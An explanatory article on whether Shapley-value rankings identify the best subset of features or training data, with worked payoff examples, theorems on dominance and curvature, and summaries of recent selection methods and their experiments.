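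*TransNRank* (2026) ranks neoantigens, altered protein fragments from tumours that the immune system may recognize. It compares two selections of 15 features from the full set of 31, one ranked by SHAP and the other by the weights in the model's input layer. After retraining, the model performed better with the SHAP selection than with the other, and not significantly worse than with all 31 features. This is evidence that SHAP improves on raw weights, but that is a fairly low standard because weights in the first layer don't account for what later layers do.

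*Cutpurse* (2026) compares choosing features by SHAP with choosing them at random in attacks that use a model's explanations to build a copy of it. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, using SHAP changed how closely the copy matched the original by an average of −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. On average, SHAP selection improved the match by about 2.6 points for decision trees but reduced it by 4.6 for logistic regression. The study measures agreement with another model rather than accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether SHAP selects good predictors.

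Removing the feature with the highest SHAP score does not always reduce accuracy much. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) did this repeatedly, running the model again each time. In the first two rounds, accuracy changed by only about 0.01. In a later round, it rose after the researchers removed the top-ranked feature, a record of whether the patient had had a stroke. The paper suggests that features with similar associations may affect performance similarly, and gives sulphates, total sulphur dioxide and citric acid as examples. When features overlap like this, retraining without one of them can recover much of the lost performance.

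## When a Shapley ranking finds the best features

Retraining a model on the selected features shows how well they perform together. The Shapley values alone can't show this, even when they are exact and measure performance rather than output, because there are too few of them. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets but only ten Shapley values. The ranking can identify the best features only if the subsets' payoffs follow a pattern that makes up for the missing information.

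### Different payoffs with the same Shapley values

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* gives an example with three clients who supply training data. The test data come in equal parts from three sources, and a model handles a source correctly only if it has trained on data from that source. In the first version, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each have data from the first two sources, and client 3 has data from the third.

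| Clients | Payoff, first version | Payoff, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 with 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both versions. In the first version all pairs are equally good, but in the second the best pairs include client 3. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which version applies. The clients here supply training examples, but the mathematics is the same for features.

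The problem doesn't depend on ties. In the secret-holder game, the Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, and every best pair includes player 1. An additive game in which the players contribute fixed amounts of 2, 4 and 4 has the same Shapley values, but its best pair is players 2 and 3. No rule that uses only the three values can choose a best pair in both games.

The paper proves that this ambiguity is general. With minor exceptions, for any list of Shapley values and any two subsets, some payoff functions with those values favour one subset and others favour the other. The values do determine how the full set compares with the empty set, because the efficiency axiom fixes the full set's payoff. With only two features, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their standalone payoffs, so the ranking always identifies the better one.

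A test based only on Shapley values therefore cannot beat guessing over all payoff functions. Suppose a test must decide whether one subset has a lower payoff than another. Its lowest chance of being right among payoff functions where the answer is yes, plus its lowest chance among those where the answer is no, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The test responds identically to two payoff functions with the same Shapley values, so when their correct answers differ, raising its chance of being right about one lowers its chance of being right about the other.

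This worst-case result covers every conceivable payoff function, including many that no real dataset would produce, so it doesn't mean that Shapley rankings are wrong half the time. Tian and colleagues point out that payoffs in machine learning come from particular data and models, and may have structure that makes Shapley values informative.

### Features that are at least as good in every coalition

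One helpful structure is dominance. Feature i dominates feature j if replacing j with i never lowers the payoff, that is, if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither.

The pairwise formula from the secret-holder game shows that a dominant feature never has the lower Shapley value:

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ [ positive weight ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S with j) ]

If i dominates j, none of the differences in payoff is negative, so φ(i) is at least φ(j). The two values are equal only if every difference is zero, which makes the features interchangeable. Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025), in *Social ranking for feature selection*, call this property desirability and consider it a reasonable requirement for a ranking.

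Suppose that each feature in a group of k dominates every feature outside the group. Any other set of k features contains at least one outsider and lacks at least one member of the group. Swapping that outsider for that member can't lower the payoff, and repeating such swaps produces the group. The group is therefore a best set of size k. Its members also have the k highest Shapley values, apart from ties with interchangeable features, so top-k selection finds a best set.

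*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves this result for training data that mix good and bad examples. To test it, the researchers flipped the labels of some examples, trained logistic regressions, and compared Shapley selection with 50,000 random subsets of each size. With no flipped labels, Shapley selection was only slightly better than the average random subset, or worse. With many flipped labels, it came close to the best random subset or beat it. They measured performance on the same data they used to calculate the Shapley values, so the results don't show how well the ranking carries over to new data.

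For features, the closest parallel is a table with columns of pure noise, unrelated to the target and to all the other columns. With ideal retraining, a noise column adds nothing to any coalition, so every other feature dominates it. A Shapley ranking can put useful features in the wrong order, but it won't put noise above any of them unless the errors in the estimated payoffs are large enough.

Being better on average at every coalition size is not enough. Suppose four features have these payoffs:

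| Features in the model | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Any one | 1 |
| A with any one other | 5 |
| B and C | 8 |
| D with B or C | 1 |
| Any three, or all four | 8 |

A's average contributions to coalitions of sizes 0 to 3 are 1, 4, 4.67 and 0. B and C each average 1, 3.67, 4.33 and 0, so A's average is at least as high as theirs at every size. By Freixas's theorem, every semivalue that gives some weight to each size ranks A first. Top-2 selection then keeps A with B or C, for a payoff of 5, while B and C together have a payoff of 8. A does not dominate B, because adding B to C gives a higher payoff than adding A to C.

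### A theorem about redundant features

Suppose feature i gives no further information about the target once feature j is known, but j still gives information once i is known. Ma and Tourani conclude in their Theorem 7 that j then has the higher Shapley value, if the data follow a faithful causal diagram and the payoff measures how accurately each subset of features predicts the target.

Their proof uses the pairwise formula and assumes that because i adds nothing to j alone, i also adds nothing to j together with any other features. That would make j dominant, but the assumption fails when a third feature makes i useful again.

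As a medical example, suppose a risk factor, X3, has variance 1. The severity of a disease, T, equals X3 plus an independent part with variance 4. A laboratory reading, X1, equals T plus interference with variance 19 and measurement error with variance 1. A second test, X2, measures the interference exactly. The payoff of a set of features is the variance of T that they explain.

| Features in the model | Variance explained |
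|---|---|
| X1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 |
| X3 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 4.17 |
| X1 and X3 | 1.67 |
| X2 and X3 | 1 |
| All three | 4.20 |

The interference is unrelated to severity, whether or not the risk factor is known. The risk factor is informative about severity, whether or not the interference is known. The theorem therefore implies that X3 has a higher Shapley value than X2, but the actual values are 2.21 for X1, 1.37 for X2 and 0.62 for X3. Each cause in the diagram has a real effect, and only one path connects any two variables, so no effects cancel out and the diagram is faithful.

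The Shapley ranking is correct here because X1 and X2 are the best pair. An analyst who relied on the theorem would expect the opposite order and might drop X2.

The theorem holds under the stronger condition that i adds nothing to any coalition that already includes j. Adding j to any coalition S then improves performance as much as adding both features, and therefore at least as much as adding i alone, so j dominates i. The condition holds, for instance, when i is a copy of j with added noise that no other feature reflects. It fails in the regression version of the secret-holder game because the suppressor measures exactly that noise.

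### Increasing functions of an additive score

Dominance also explains the earlier theorem that top-k selection works for every k when the payoff is an increasing function of an additive score. Replacing a feature with one that has a larger score never lowers the total score, so it never lowers the payoff.

Independent measurements of the same quantity have this structure. Suppose the target has variance 1, and each feature equals the target plus its own independent noise. A measurement's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. A model whose measurements have total precision P explains P/(1 + P) of the target's variance.

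With precisions of 1, 2 and 4, the three features explain 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 alone, but only 7/8 together. Their Shapley values are about 0.19, 0.29 and 0.40. The features overlap heavily, yet the ranking still gives the best subset of every size, so overlap isn't enough to make a Shapley ranking fail. The guarantee requires independent noise terms, so it doesn't cover a suppressor, which measures another feature's noise.

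*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* gives a practical check for this condition. It fits an increasing function of an additive score to sampled payoffs and measures how much of the variation the function fails to explain. The fit can reuse the models already trained to estimate the Shapley values. Across 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, a better fit correlated with better Shapley selection.

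A poor fit was harder to interpret, because selection sometimes worked well and sometimes badly when the fit was poor. The researchers are also less confident about using the measure to compare datasets from different fields. For features, a good fit would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the error can be small on average across all subsets but large for the best one.

### The curvature bound

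*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that weakens as features overlap more. It applies to payoffs that are monotone and submodular. Submodularity rules out synergy, because it means that a feature never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one contained in it.

Chi and colleagues prove that the k features with the highest Shapley values have a payoff of at least (1 − c)² times the best payoff for k features, where c is the curvature of the payoff. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest ratio of a feature's removal loss to its standalone payoff. It is 0 when the payoff is additive and 1 when some feature is useful alone but adds nothing to the full set.

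The bound follows from a few inequalities. Under a submodular payoff, everything a feature adds lies between its removal loss and its standalone payoff. Its Shapley value lies in the same range, so it is at least (1 − c) times the standalone payoff. Let K be the k features with the highest Shapley values and B the best set of k features. Then:

v(K) ≥ (1 − c) × standalone payoffs in K

≥ (1 − c) × Shapley values in K

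≥ (1 − c) × Shapley values in B

≥ (1 − c)² × standalone payoffs in B

≥ (1 − c)² × v(B)

Each line refers to the sum over the set. The third step holds because no other k features have a larger total Shapley value.

The selected features have at least 81% of the best payoff when the curvature is 0.1, but the guarantee drops to 25% when the curvature is 0.5. In the three-feature example from Rozemberczki and colleagues, feature 1 has a standalone payoff of 7 and a removal loss of 2, which gives a curvature of 5/7 and a guarantee of about 8%. The Shapley ranking in that example is still correct for every k. Just one duplicated column raises the curvature to 1 and reduces the guarantee to zero, even if the duplicate ranks too low to be selected.

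High curvature is therefore a reason to check the selection, but it is not evidence that the selection is bad. Chi and colleagues say the bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

In another experiment, they made training examples within each class more alike by averaging their features. As the similarity rose from none to complete, mean accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.595 for Shapley selection and from 0.720 to 0.590 for Banzhaf selection. These drops are consistent with the bound, but Chi and colleagues did not calculate the curvature. Averaging the features also changes what a model can learn from the data, so worse selection may not account for the whole drop.

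### When the number of features is not fixed

Chi and colleagues judge a ranking by the average payoff of its top features, taken over every number of features from one to the full set. This suits an analyst who doesn't yet know how many features she can use and considers every number equally likely. Averaging in this way can change how good a Shapley ranking looks.

In the five-feature example, A, B and C are worth 12 if all three are present, and D and E are worth 3 each.

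| Order of selection | Payoffs with 1 to 5 features | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (Shapley ranking) | 0, 0, 12, 15, 18 | 9 |
| D, A, B, C, E | 3, 3, 3, 15, 18 | 8.4 |
| D, E, A, B, C | 3, 6, 6, 6, 18 | 7.8 |

The Shapley ranking has the highest average of any order, although it is useless to someone who can keep only two features. In the secret-holder game, however, its average is 8, lower than the 9 from choosing player 2, then player 1, then player 3.

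Dynamic programming can find the best order by working backwards from the full set, but it requires the payoff of every subset. Chi and colleagues compared orders found this way with nine existing ways of ranking training examples, including the Shapley value and random selection. On each of eight datasets, the best existing method scored between 8.4% and 23.8% below the optimal order. The best existing method was the Shapley value on three datasets, its variant Beta Shapley on two, and random selection on one.

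### Combining Shapley values for each test case

Tian and colleagues call a payoff "Shapley-informative" if the sum of the Shapley values in a subset predicts the subset's payoff well. Specifically, for a random subset of m players, some fixed function of that sum must be within ε of the true payoff with probability at least 1 − δ. For an additive payoff, the sum equals the payoff, so both ε and δ are zero.

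Accuracy over a whole test set often fails this condition, because the sum doesn't show whether the selected examples help with the same test cases or with different ones.

Tian and colleagues therefore calculate separate Shapley values for each test case, with a payoff of 1 if the model gets that case right and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that, for a given test case, adding a particular training example either never turns a right answer into a wrong one or never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The model then usually gets the case right if the Shapley values of the examples it was trained on add up to more than some threshold. In one calculation for subsets of 400 out of 2,000 examples, the chance of an error was at most 0.0036.

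That chance applies to random subsets. The subset with the highest scores is not random, so a small δ doesn't guarantee that its payoff will match the prediction.

For each test case, the new method, NASH, sums the Shapley values of the selected examples and applies a function with diminishing returns to the sum. It then adds up the results across test cases. It selects examples one at a time, always taking the one that raises this total most. An example that helps with a poorly covered test case therefore scores higher than one that helps with a well-covered case. Averaging the Shapley values over all test cases instead would just give the ordinary Shapley value, because of the additivity axiom.

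This resolves the second version of the three-client example. Clients 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for each of the first two sources, and client 3 has a value of 1 for the third.

| Clients selected | Sum for source 1 | Sum for source 2 | Sum for source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both rows add up to 2, so ordinary Shapley values can't distinguish them. With diminishing returns, the second row scores higher because it is more even, and it also has the higher payoff.

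NASH does not solve the problem of synergy. Suppose the payoffs in the five-feature example are numbers of correct test cases, with 12 that need A, B and C together, three that need D and three that need E. Selecting A and B gives a sum of 2/3 on each of 12 cases, while selecting D and E gives a sum of 1 on each of six. With diminishing returns, a sum of 2/3 receives at least two thirds of the credit for a sum of 1, so A and B receive at least as much credit as eight cases with a sum of 1. NASH therefore selects A and B over D and E, even though A and B alone get no test cases right.

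Counting only the cases whose sum reaches the threshold of 1 would correctly favour D and E. Tian and colleagues use the smoother function because estimating a threshold for every case would take too much computation.

In their experiments, NASH beat both Shapley and random selection at every size tested, for models ranging from logistic regression to the language model Llama-2-7B. NASH adds little computation because the Shapley calculation already records which test cases each model gets right. Once the Shapley values were available, selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took 53.4 seconds with 5,000 test cases. These experiments selected training examples, so they don't show how well the method would select features.

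### Selecting features in rounds

In the forward version of the algorithm by Cohen and colleagues, each round works as follows:

1. Draw random orders of at most d of the remaining features.
2. Measure what each feature adds to the features already selected and those before it in the order.
3. Average these contributions and select the highest-scoring feature or features.
4. Stop when no remaining feature scores above a chosen threshold.

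In the experiments, the backward version eliminated 50 or 100 features at a time. The limit d ranged from 3 to 20, for datasets with 278 to 20,000 features.

If d is 1, the forward version scores each feature only by its immediate gain, as ordinary forward selection does. In the five-feature example, it would select D and E and then stop, because none of A, B and C adds anything on its own. With d = 3, it would also select D and E first, but A, B and C would then score 4 each, so it would continue until it had all five features and a payoff of 18. An analyst who can keep only three features would still not get the best three, because she would have D, E and one of the others.

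Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect in data on internet advertisements. With d = 1, the algorithm selected none of the 1,558 features, because no single feature changed the classifier's accuracy. With d = 20, it found useful combinations and did slightly better than the other methods, all of which were between 94% and 96% accurate. On a heart arrhythmia dataset, the backward version reached 84% accuracy with 21 of 278 features. But on a set of text documents, a filter that scored each feature alone did best, so larger coalitions are not always worth the computation.

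*Feature Selection by a Mechanism Design* (Hu, 2021) changes the efficiency axiom instead. It argues that the scores should add up to the expected performance of the true model, whose features are unknown, rather than the performance of the full model, which contains irrelevant features. If all possible models of the same size are equally likely, this requirement gives each size from 0 to n features a probability of 1/(n + 1).

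The resulting score multiplies each Shapley weight by (n − s)/(n + 1), where s is the number of features already in the coalition. With three features, contributions at sizes 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12, while the Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/3. The new weights are half those of Beta(2,1), so the two scores rank features identically. In the secret-holder game, the new score puts player 1 even further behind, at 0.75 compared with 2.58 for each of the other players.

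Hu's method, however, tests whether each feature's average contribution differs significantly from zero, rather than selecting the top k. It accepts every feature that passes and repeats the test on the rest. This would keep the secret holder, but also both players who can substitute for each other, because all three can pass in the first round. A redundant copy fails only if the other copy was accepted in an earlier round.

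In simulations with 20 candidate features and 100 observations, Hu's method identified exactly the right set about 92% of the time. Five common alternatives, including stepwise regression and the lasso, averaged 34%. When ten features were relevant, for example, Hu's method with R² as the payoff found the right set in 922 of 1,000 datasets, compared with 604 for stepwise regression and 14 for the lasso. The alternatives failed mostly because they kept irrelevant features.

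These results measure how well a method recovers the variables in a linear equation, not how well it predicts with a limited number of features. Also, an irrelevant feature would eventually pass the significance test if its score were averaged over enough orders. R² never falls when a feature is added, so even an irrelevant feature has a small positive score, as Hu acknowledges. The test's standard error reflects only the random choice of orders, so averaging over more than the 100 used in the simulations would make it smaller.

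Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) also work in rounds in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, but their aim is to estimate the top of a chosen ranking more accurately. They repeatedly score features on random parts of the data and discard the lower half. If the exact Shapley ranking leads to the wrong pair, a better estimate of it only selects that pair more reliably. Their guarantee also assumes that any two features tend to keep their order as the pool shrinks, but the secret holder ranks first when the pool has four copies of player 2 and last when it has two.

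### Choosing a measure

Removal loss would correct the secret-holder ranking, but it fails when two features are copies of each other. In the earlier example, either of two identical columns provides a payoff of 12 and a third feature adds 5, so the removal losses are 0, 0 and 5. An analyst who discards both copies because their removal losses are zero lowers the payoff from 17 to 5. She can avoid this by removing one copy and recalculating, since the other copy's removal loss then rises to 12.

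The lex-cel ranking proposed by Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby has a similar weakness. It sorts the coalitions by payoff and ranks features by how many of the best coalitions include them, using the next-best coalitions to break ties. In the secret-holder game, three coalitions earn the top payoff of 10. Player 1 belongs to all three and each other player belongs to two, so player 1 ranks first and top-2 selection finds a best pair. But top-1 selection chooses player 1, who earns nothing alone.

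Gourvès and colleagues prove that lex-cel gives the same ranking as removal loss when the payoff is monotone and no two removal losses are equal. If removing feature i lowers the payoff most, every coalition that scores higher than the full set without i must include i. This equivalence allows a much faster calculation, which took about a 700th of the time SHAP needed on a dataset with 15 features.

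Which measure to use therefore depends on the question. The table gives the approximate number of models to train for 20 features, assuming each subset needs a new model.

| Question | Measure | Models to train | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature is best alone? | Standalone payoff | 20 | Misses features that are useful only in combination |
| What would the full model lose without this feature? | Removal loss | 21 | Gives zero to both of two identical features |
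| Which five features are best together? | Payoff of every set of five | 15,504 | Impractical with many features, and the winning score needs checking on new data |
| Which five are probably good together, at lower cost? | Forward selection, one feature at a time | 90 | Can miss synergy and can't undo an early choice |
| What is each feature's fair share of the full model's performance? | Shapley value | About 1 million for exact values, or up to 2,000 with 100 random orders | Does not generally identify the best subset |
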